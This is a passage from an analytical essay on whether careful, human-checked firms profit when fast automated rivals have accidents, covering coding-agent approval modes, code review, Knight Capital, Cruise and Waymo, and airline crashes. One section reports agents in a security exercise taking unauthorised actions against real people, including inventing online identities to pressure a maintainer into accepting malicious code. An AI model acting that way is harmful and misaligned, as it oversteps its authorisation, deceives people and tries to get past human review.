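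Anthropic's field data point the same way as the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

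The denominator is again a problem, because the published rates count only flagged sessions. Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in each mode and ten in each mode end in serious harm, so the two are equally dangerous. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 400 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are about 6.3% and 2.5%. Automatic sessions might be flagged more often because long unattended sessions contain more that looks odd. The published gap would then appear without any difference in safety. The bias could also run the other way. The people who choose auto mode may also differ from those who don't, in skill or in the kind of work they give the agent. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish serious harms per session, or better still per finished piece of work, for all sessions.

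Simon Willison, an independent developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that approving every step does not produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is better. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do damage. PocketOS would have been better off with that restriction than with either kind of check.

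Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and a later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Developers who want to approve each action now have to opt in. If Anthropic's numbers are even roughly right, those who do are spending time on approvals that provide little real human checking.

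### Where people do catch errors

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Some of the rejected plans were surely harmless, since a user may prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors users catch. It does show that people read plans. A plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and users can compare it with what they want. Requests to run a single command can come dozens of times a day, and judging them takes knowledge that users may not have.

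In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a person caught an agent taking unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agent was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran 122 times with several models. Agents took such actions in 10 of the runs. The Institute counted 19 actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without some of its usual safeguards.

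In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The maintainer, who decides which changes go in, had to approve it first. The agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. Red Sky Alliance reports that the maintainer closed the request.

The maintainer's check worked even though the agent was actively trying to get past it, which made the task much harder than the one the testers faced. But the maintainer was reviewing a single change from a stranger to a familiar project, with no deadline, which is nearly the reverse of the conditions at an approval prompt. This is also only one case, and malicious code that a maintainer had approved might have gone unnoticed. The intended victim caught the agent after the Institute, which ran it, did not stop it at that step. An actor whose own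 agents run unchecked cannot expect every stranger they bother to be as careful.

A slower actor could learn from this and from Amazon's new rule by letting the agent handle small reversible steps and having people check plans, access to live systems and code from outside. Anthropic recommends that users review changes to important live systems themselves. But it is hard to win by being careful in this way, because a fast rival can adopt the same policy and reading one plan per task takes only a few minutes.

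### Twice the output, and reverts stayed flat

The experiment concerned single commands, but a company cares about the resulting code. Here the human check is usually *code review*, in which a colleague reads a developer's proposed change to the shared code, called a *pull request*, before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which code review came under heavy strain. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

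They reached that goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to about 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled roughly 90% of them as written by AI. Not all of the increase came from AI, because the company also changed in other ways over those months. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times. Pull requests also got larger, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

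Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automatic reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. Throughout, people approved roughly half of all pull requests without comment, and may have given these approvals with little scrutiny.

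If human review had been catching many serious errors, we would expect more bad code to get through without it, and developers to undo, or *revert*, more of their changes. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat, and if anything fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a request for a new feature. These results are discouraging for a slower competitor who hoped that faster rivals would make more errors.

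He and colleagues are cautious about how much their evidence proves. Reverts and quick fixes miss outages, defects that surface months later, and code that works but that nobody understands any more. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the usage levels of April 2026, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes might be for old bugs that people now had time to address, or for new ones that the AI had introduced, and without records of when each bug arose, nobody can tell which. Slower, human-checked developers might still benefit from waiting, but only if the hidden defects are both numerous and expensive.

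Because the revert rate stayed constant, the number of reverts rose with output. At April 2026 usage, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before. Working faster increased the company's mistakes along with its work, as in the refund example, but mistakes grew by less than work did.

The company had generous AI budgets, many new code repositories and enthusiastic management, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The decline in code review is more widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, their reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes that showed no trace of AI, so reviewers are checking all code less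 closely.

The company that He and colleagues studied would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026 to keep each reviewer's workload at its earlier level. A competitor that requires a person to read every change carefully has to hire the extra reviewers or ship less. It recovers the cost only if those reviewers catch expensive errors that neither the automatic reviewers nor two weeks of use would have revealed.

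## Pricing the accident for the rival: Knight Capital and the profits of fast trading

A competitor who waits for a fast rival's accident is betting that the accident will cost the rival more than its speed has earned. Stock trading is a good place to test this, because a trading firm's accounts record both amounts in dollars. The industry's best-known accident happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 and led to a detailed order from the regulator.

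Knight was a *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to both buy and sell shares and earns the small difference between the two prices. It accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Automated models did nearly all of its market making, and nobody approved the individual trades. Some of the models did *high-frequency trading*, automated trading that holds positions for seconds or less and earns very little on each trade.

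### The eighth server

The fullest account of the accident is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a running count of the shares bought to stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another place in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg unable to stop, but nobody found out because nobody was using it.

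Seven years later, as the New York Stock Exchange prepared to open a new programme for small investors' orders, Knight wrote code to take part in it. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight put the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. On seven servers the setting now started the new code, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

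Between 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. For each one, the router kept sending small orders to the exchanges without checking how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Over 45 minutes the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others it was "short" by $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

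Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, about $10 million for each minute of the accident and over $2 million for each of the 212 orders. Popper (2012) gave the same per-minute figure in the New York Times the next day, when Knight put its loss at $440 million.

### Forty-five minutes with people watching

Knight formally had human supervision, and its staff could have intervened. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account where Knight kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. It also did not show each account's limit, so staff had to know the limits themselves.

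The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. As at Three Mile Island, the people in charge were awake and free to act, but they did not know what was wrong and had no procedure for when to disconnect the router from the market.

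The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the accident in about a second, but it might also have interrupted legitimate trading, since ordinary unmatched trades passed through the same account. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half. If Knight had then lost the same share of its positions as it actually did, about 7%, the accident would have cost $14 million.

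Neither a stop like this nor a second technician checking the eight servers would have delayed trades on an ordinary day. Knight could therefore have kept its speed and avoided nearly all of the loss, which is bad news for a slower competitor. The SEC's remedy did not require slower trading either. Knight had to hire a consultant to review how it released software and whether it linked its limits to its orders "on an automated, pre-trade basis". The SEC criticised Knight for having no second person check new code, a gap much like the one Amazon closed by requiring peer review. But it did not require a person to approve trades, a rule that would have helped firms that already worked that way.

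The faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen, but this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because Knight had ignored a warning. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of its desks kept using the test data to generate real prices on the Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC concluded that it had tried only to prevent the same problem from happening again.

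### The cost in years of profit

Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, puts the trading loss at $457.6 million and breaks down the company's results by type of business. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, before tax. The last column was calculated by adding the three years.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | 209.9 | 256.1 | −368.5 | 97.5 |
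| Electronic trading services for clients | 37.4 | 49.5 | 37.1 | 124.0 |
| Institutional sales and trading | −19.5 | −44.4 | −124.2 | −188.1 |
| Corporate costs and other | −77.9 | −74.1 | −81.1 | −233.0 |
| Whole company | 150.0 | 187.1 | −536.7 | −199.6 |

Market making earned $465.9 million in 2010 and 2011, so the 45-minute accident cost almost exactly two years of its profit. From 2010 to 2012, including the accident, the market-making business still made $97.5 million. Without the accident and two smaller one-off losses, it would have made $127 million in 2012.

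The accident cost Knight $457.6 million before tax, about two and a half years of the whole company's 2011 pre-tax profit. Comparing the loss with Knight's 2011 net income of $115.2 million exaggerates it to about four years of earnings, because net income is measured after tax and a company that loses money owes less tax. Knight booked a tax benefit of $189.6 million for 2012. The SEC (2013) added a $12 million penalty in its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the market. That was a little more than three weeks of 2011 pre-tax profit, so nearly all of the financial damage came from losses in the market rather than from the penalty.

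The institutional business is the nearest thing in the table to a slower actor. Its staff dealt with pension funds and other large investors, largely through personal relationships, and it lost money in all three years even without any runaway software. The comparison is loose because this part of Knight also included reverse mortgages and asset management, and because restructuring charges and write-downs made its results look worse. Knight reported $131.1 million of write-downs there in 2012, after the accident forced it to reassess the value of its assets. Without those and a loss on Facebook's stock-market debut, the business would have earned $16.3 million. A competitor with only this kind of business would still not have earned enough to profit much from Knight's accident.

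### What the speed was earning

Strictly speaking, a slower actor should compare the accident only with the extra profit the fast actor made from speed, not with its total profit. For some businesses the two are very different. The automatic shop would still sell goods if clerks approved its refunds, so most of its profit doesn't depend on fast refunds.

According to Knight Capital Group (2013), the firm traded an average of $25.3 billion of US shares a day in 2011, in about 3.6 million trades, and earned 1.06 hundredths of a percent of their value. The average trade was therefore worth about $7,000 and brought in about 74 cents. If a clerk had taken five seconds to approve each trade, Knight would have needed more than 770 clerks working without a pause through the six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

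The delay would hurt Knight more than the clerks' wages. If the share price moved against Knight by a hundredth of a percent while the clerk was reading, Knight would lose its 74 cents. Moves in the other direction would not make up for this, because customers who could trade elsewhere would mostly accept Knight's old price when it favored them. Knight also told its investors that clients tracked how fast their orders went through. A human-checked firm could hardly have done this work, so we can reasonably count the whole profit from market making as earnings from speed.

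A slower firm could not have picked up Knight's customers during the weeks when they were nervous, because they wanted a service it could not provide.

### A firm with money left that nearly closed

Knight had $1.46 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of 2011, about three times what it lost in the accident. It still came within days of closing, and its auditors expressed substantial doubt about whether it could continue.

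Knight funded its daily business with short-term borrowing, which lenders could refuse to renew the next morning. Knight Capital Group (2012) told shareholders that the loss had caused customers and trading partners to lose confidence, which would have threatened its ability to operate without new money. Its cash at the end of 2011 was $467.6 million, about equal to the combined cost of the accident and the legal proceedings that followed. A firm that needs other people's trust every day can therefore fail after an accident much smaller than its total capital. When a slower actor tries to guess which rivals an accident could ruin, how they borrow may matter as much as how much they earn.

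Bloomberg's *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012) reports that by Sunday 5 August, Knight had opened its books to private-equity firms and at least one competitor. Before the market opened on Monday, a group of investors put in $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company. They paid the equivalent of about $1.50 per ordinary share, which had never closed below $11.55 in the three months before July. The stock exchange's rules would normally have required a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for companies that could not survive the delay.

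Shareholders thus lost far more than the trading loss. Knight's book value (what it owns minus what it owes) fell from $15.13 a share to $4.07 in a year. An investment of $100 in Knight at the end of 2007 was worth $82 at the end of 2011, while $100 in an index of similar brokers had shrunk to $35 in the financial crisis. A year later the Knight shares were worth $24 and the index $43. The accident and the rescue had more than wiped out the large lead Knight had built over its competitors in four years.

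However, a rival competes with Knight's business rather than its shareholders, and the business recovered quickly. Fortune (2012) reported in September that trading at Knight had fallen sharply, but according to the annual report, volumes in its electronic services for clients had recovered by the end of that month. Knight's chief executive claimed in January that the firm had just had its highest share of small investors' trading in two years. He had a merger to complete and so had reason to sound optimistic, but the company also reported a profit for the quarter.

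Excluding one-off losses, Knight's profit from market making was $129.1 million lower in 2012 than in 2011. Knight blamed this partly on customers who left after the accident and partly on a quieter stock market and higher costs. Even if departing customers had caused the whole fall, they would have cost Knight less than a third as much as the 45 minutes of trading. This part of the damage was small and brief, which matters to a slower actor who expects an accident to drive a rival's customers away.

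### Who collected the money

Most of Knight's loss went to other traders, because whenever it paid too much for a share, the seller got a good price. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Nobody has published a list of those who gained. Fortune cited some estimates that high-frequency traders did about two-thirds of US stock trading at the time. If the firms on the other side of Knight's trades were typical of the market, fast actors collected most of the money. Their share may well have been higher, since a computer is more likely than a person to notice within seconds that someone is overpaying.

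The exchanges could have changed this by cancelling the trades, as they sometimes do after obvious errors. Themis Trading, a broker that often criticises high-speed trading, complained that Goldman Sachs had its faulty options trades cancelled in a later accident while Knight had to keep its own, though Themis admitted that it might not have all the facts. The cost of an automated error to the firm that made it therefore depends partly on someone else's decision, and cancelling a trade moves the loss to the people who thought they had made a good deal.

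Goldman may also have gained from Knight's accident. According to press reports, it bought Knight's unwanted positions in one block after the market closed that day. How much it made from them, if anything, is unknown.

The investors who rescued Knight with $400 million could claim 267 million shares, which were worth about $1 billion at the closing price of $3.74 on 19 February 2013. Their paper gain of roughly $600 million was larger than the trading loss. They could not have sold so many shares at once at that price, which also reflected a takeover that Knight had agreed to in December. They had taken the risk that the firm would fail, and their gain came almost entirely from the old shareholders.

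Getco, an electronic trading firm from Chicago, bought Knight for $1.4 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*. The deal closed in July 2013 and created a company called KCG. Business Insider reports that Virtu Financial, another electronic market maker, had tried and failed to buy Knight in 2012. Virtu announced in July 2017 that it had bought KCG, also for about $1.4 billion (Virtu Financial, 2017). WatersTechnology's *Virtu Financial Buys KCG* describes the purchase as a merger of two high-frequency trading firms.

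None of the companies that took over Knight's business was a slower actor. Among the winners, the closest to one was Jefferies, an investment bank. Cleary Gottlieb's *$1.4 Billion Merger of KCG Holdings and Virtu Financial* (2017) lists Jefferies as KCG's largest shareholder, committed to cast 24.5% of the votes for the sale to Virtu. Jefferies profited as an owner of the fast business, without having to trade better than Knight. A slower actor with enough cash can do the same, but it has to be ready to invest within a few days of the accident. This kind of gain is as available to a pension fund or a billionaire as it is to a careful competitor.

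One of Knight's rivals for small investors' orders grew after the accident, but this was probably not a win for a different way of trading. Fortune reported that a New York Stock Exchange system launched in August, designed to draw orders away from the venues that high-frequency traders used, was gaining volume. That system is also electronic, and Knight had meant to trade on it. It appears to be the programme for which Knight had written its new code.

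### One losing day in six years

Virtu's reputation is almost the opposite of Knight's. Its 2014 filing to sell shares to the public reported a loss on only one of the 1,238 trading days from the start of 2009 to the end of 2013. The next year's filing updated the figure to one day in 1,485 (Melin, *The Secret Success Sauce Inside Virtu Financial's S-1 Filing*). The company meant this record to impress investors, but Fortune (2015) notes that critics of high-frequency trading took it as a sign of unfair advantages.

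Arithmetic explains most of it. In the first quarter of 2014 Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6% of them earned nothing or lost money. In a simplified version, every trade wins or loses one dollar, 50.4% of trades win, and each is independent of the others:

*average result per trade = 0.504 − 0.496 = $0.008*

*average result per day = 3.2 million × $0.008 = $25,600*

*typical variation per day = √3.2 million × $1 ≈ $1,800*

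A losing day would have to fall about fourteen standard deviations below the average, which would in practice never happen. Virtu's real trades vary in size and are not fully independent, so its margin of safety is smaller. But a tiny edge on millions of separate trades still makes ordinary bad luck almost disappear from the daily result.

Averaging over many trades does nothing against a fault that they all share. Knight's 4 million trades on 1 August did not average out, because the same broken function made every one of them. Virtu's single losing day also came from a shared fault, though a much milder one. Bloomberg's *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)* reports that the company missed a special dividend payment on a stock, which threw off its model and cost it a seven-figure sum. Years of steady profits are therefore very weak evidence about a fast trader's accident risk.

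Virtu had no accident on Knight's scale in those 1,485 trading days, but that is weak evidence that its risk was low. If its true risk had been one such accident every 495 trading days on average, or about one every two years, it would still have had a 5% chance of getting through the whole period without one. By the usual 95% standard, Virtu's six-year record therefore cannot rule out a rate of one such accident every two years, which would have wiped out all of Knight's profit from market making. At the end of 2013, Virtu's owners had about $450 million in the firm, less than Knight lost in 45 minutes.

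Virtu's controls are a better reason to think that its risk was lower than that. Its system freezes any trading strategy whose revenue goes outside preset limits and alerts the staff. Bloomberg's reporter heard another program, the Watcher, announce a problem because Virtu had tried to cancel a $1 million currency contract and the exchange had not confirmed this within five seconds. The confirmation arrived after seven seconds.

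Virtu has some human supervision, since a person did look into the currency contract. But nobody had to approve the order before it went out, and software selected what a person would review. Virtu has accepted that its automatic freeze may cost it some profit on the rare days when markets are extremely volatile, and it keeps its speed on all the others. That is a much smaller sacrifice than the hopeful view of a slower actor's chances assumes. Virtu Financial's *2025 Annual Report* gives its trading income for that year, by its own adjusted measure and before most of its running costs, as $2.1 billion, or $8.6 million a day, which is less than Knight was losing every minute.

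### Knight and Virtu are both bad samples

Writers who doubt the value of speed tend to cite Knight, while those who admire it tend to cite firms like Virtu, so both are choosing firms by how they turned out. Pooling the two firms gives one disaster in roughly a decade of combined trading, but that isn't a reliable base rate, since Knight is in the sample because of its disaster.

In a hypothetical industry, 20 fast firms each earn $100 million a year for five years, and during that time one of them has an accident that costs $460 million. The industry earns $10 billion and loses 4.6% of it. Someone who studies only the firm that had the accident will see that it lost nearly all of the $500 million it earned and wrongly conclude that speed hardly pays, while studying only the other 19 would make speed seem free of risk.

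The 4.6% is the right figure for a slower competitor because it competes with the whole industry. If it had only one rival, as a country at war might, a single accident could decide the contest. But if one of twenty fast rivals fails, the other 19 are at least as well placed as the slower firm to take the failed firm's customers.

The real percentage for stock trading is hard to find because the publicly known accidents are not a fair sample. Knight's $7.5 million error of 2011 is on record mainly because a much larger one led the SEC to examine the firm's history. After other errors, exchanges may cancel the trades, so the firm responsible loses little and has no reason to talk about it. These gaps make fast trading look safer than it is. A small firm that lost its capital to a software fault and closed without publicity would also be missing, both from the public record of accidents and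 from any average of surviving firms' profits.

The comparison should also count the mistakes of slower firms, since a trader who types an order by hand can add a zero. Even at Knight, the 2011 error began with people who left the wrong data in place, and the 2012 error with a technician who overlooked a server. In both cases automation turned a slip into a large loss. A firm whose staff entered every order would probably have made more mistakes and lost less on each, but it would still have lost something, and it would not have had Knight's $466 million of profit from the two years before to cover the loss.

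## Seeing who takes the rival's place: self-driving cars and airline crashes

Knight's customers soon came back, and the firm that bought it, Getco, traded as fast as Knight had. Driverless taxis are a better example for the hopeful view. One company lost its licence within weeks of an accident, and its closest competitor went on to dominate the business.

### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

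Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Because its detection system did not register that she was underneath, the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. A human driver might well have hit her too, but few would then have moved the car before looking under it.

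According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road-safety regulator the following morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part failed to play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It handed over the full video the same day but never corrected its written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

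The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, acted much sooner. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who can take over, so the regulator had made it bring back the human check. Nobody can say how long the suspension would have lasted if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, but a rival that reports its accidents honestly may be back at work much sooner.

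On 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and, as quoted in Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Cruise's problems went beyond the crash. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts its operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million. At that rate, the criminal fine equalled about four hours of losses. Unlike Knight, which had years of profit before its accident, Cruise depended on its owner's funding.

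### Where Waymo's passengers came from

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its licence stayed in force, and Alphabet was investing in it as GM lost patience. Reuters' *Alphabet’s Waymo robotaxi unit doubles its paid rides in three months* mentions a planned investment of $5 billion over several years.

The ride figures below come from three secondary sources that collect Waymo's and Alphabet's announcements: Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly robotaxi rides in less than a year*, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* and the forecasting site FutureSearch.

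| Date | Paid Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Alphabet has not published a higher number since March 2026. FutureSearch estimates the true figure is 550,000 to 700,000, because Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November.

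By May 2024 Cruise had been without its California permits for seven months, and most of the passengers who were going to switch to Waymo had presumably done so. Waymo's rides then grew tenfold in under two years, so most of the new passengers must have come from somewhere else, such as new cities and cars with human drivers. The accident helped this later growth by removing a rival that might have competed for those passengers.

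So the company that gained was Waymo, whose cars also drive themselves. Its staff can advise a car remotely when it requests help, but nobody approves its turns. It is harder to establish whether Waymo was also more careful than the rival it replaced. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but Waymo also has by far the most driverless cars. A better measure is the crash rate per million miles, which is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's own claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

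People who drive for a living did not benefit. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 2026) reported an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though other things may also have changed in that time. Three years after the worst accident in the driverless-taxi business, there is no sign that it sent passengers back to human drivers in any lasting way.

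### Uber's crash, and why nobody gained from it

An earlier and deadlier accident had no such winner. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. To avoid jerky rides, Uber had switched off automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, and it relied on a safety driver to step in. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Like the Patriot crews, she was supervising a machine that did nearly all the work.

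Arizona barred Uber's test cars, and Uber stopped testing for months. But the cars carried no paying customers for a competitor to take, and Uber's ordinary business with human drivers continued as before. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another driverless-vehicle developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber has since returned to driverless cars as a broker. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, Uber plans to have 700 robotaxis from various makers on its app by the end of 2026 and 2,000 a year later.

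Comparing the two crashes suggests that a death is not enough to help a competitor, because customers also need an alternative they can switch to. In San Francisco, a passenger who had used Cruise could book a Waymo for the same trip. The licence also mattered, because Knight could keep trading after its accident while Cruise could no longer carry passengers. The woman's injuries probably made the DMV act faster and more harshly, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the false report.

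The same regulator has since restricted Waymo over incidents in which nobody was hurt. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing the traffic. Similar incidents had happened in May, and Waymo's repairs had not stopped them. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let it keep its licence for city streets. Waymo stopped selling freeway rides in its other markets too, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

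This time human drivers are the competitors best placed to gain. InsideEVs describes Waymo as far ahead of Tesla and the other robotaxi companies, so a passenger who wants to take the freeway will mostly have to call a human driver. In San Antonio, where Waymo does not use freeways, a reporter for KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) paid about the same for a Waymo as for an Uber, but the Waymo took 31 minutes to make a trip that usually takes about 15. Most of the travellers KSAT asked at the airport said they would choose the car with a driver if it was faster and cost the same, though KSAT asked only a handful of people at one airport. The advantage will last only until the DMV is satisfied with Waymo's corrections. Remote staff cannot do much to shorten the wait, because the delay in reaching a remote operator becomes a serious problem at 70 miles an hour,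 as the journalist Andrew Hawkins told KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

### What airline crashes do to other airlines

Two car companies are a tiny sample. Airlines have had many more accidents, and because many airlines are publicly traded, economists can measure how investors expect one airline's crash to affect its rivals. All airlines use human pilots, so these studies cannot compare automated firms with human-checked ones, but they show when a competitor's accident helps.

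After an airline crash, some passengers avoid that airline and book with a competitor, which helps the competitor and is called *switching*. Others become afraid of flying and stay home or drive, which hurts every airline. Economists call this second effect a *negative spillover*. The change in a competitor's bookings after the crash shows only the sum of the two effects.

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate them. They used crashes between 1978 and 1996 and the shares of US-listed airlines. For each airline that had not crashed they took the *abnormal return*, the part of its share price movement that the market as a whole does not explain, and related it to how much its markets overlapped with those of the airline that had:

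*abnormal return = fear + switching × overlap*

An airline that shares no markets with the crashed one can't win its passengers, so its abnormal stock return reflects only fear of flying. If airlines with more overlap do better, the difference reflects passengers switching to them. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear lowers every airline's share price by 1% and that full overlap raises it by 4%. An airline with no overlap loses 1%, one with a quarter breaks even, and one with half gains 1%. If the average overlap in the industry is a quarter, the average effect on competitors is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that crashes do not affect them. This may explain why a 1987 study by Chance and Ferris, cited by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation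 Disasters*, found that a crash affected the airline involved but not the rest of the industry.

The size of the disaster matters too. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that competitors' shares rise after crashes with few deaths and fall after large disasters. In the formula's terms, fear seems to grow faster than switching as deaths rise. Akyildirim and colleagues, in a study of 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019, also found that trouble spread from the airline involved to an index of aviation shares. A slower actor is therefore more likely to gain from a rival's small accident than from a spectacular one.

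Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be exaggerated. Akyildirim and colleagues report an estimate by Kaplanski and Levy that the stock market loses more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster whose actual cost is no more than $1 billion, and that prices recover within about two days. Passengers' behaviour is better evidence, and it is less encouraging for rivals. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* examined fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997. After a large airline crashed, passengers did not move to other large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers. Small airlines did better when another small airline crashed, since they could raise their fares, perhaps because passengers saw them as safer. A slower actor is often the smaller one, so a large rival's accident may frighten away the slower actor's customers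 first.

Rivals gained most clearly when an airline failed. Jayanti and Jayanti (2011), in *Effects of airline bankruptcies*, found that competitors' shares rose around the time a major airline filed for bankruptcy or shut down. Cruise's case fits this result better than it fits the crash studies, because Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, left the market after its accident.

### Why careful airlines cannot sell their care

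If passengers care about safety, an airline with an excellent record should be able to charge more for it. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, explains why this rarely happens. In his model a passenger compares the difference in fares with the difference in risk, and prefers the safer airline if

*value of avoiding a crash > difference in fare ÷ difference in risk*

If the safer airline charges $5 more and its crash risk is lower by one in a million per flight, it will attract passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than $5 million. But passengers have no good way to learn the difference in risk, and airlines of the same kind and region usually have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart. Airlines conclude that passengers would not notice extra safety, let alone pay for it.

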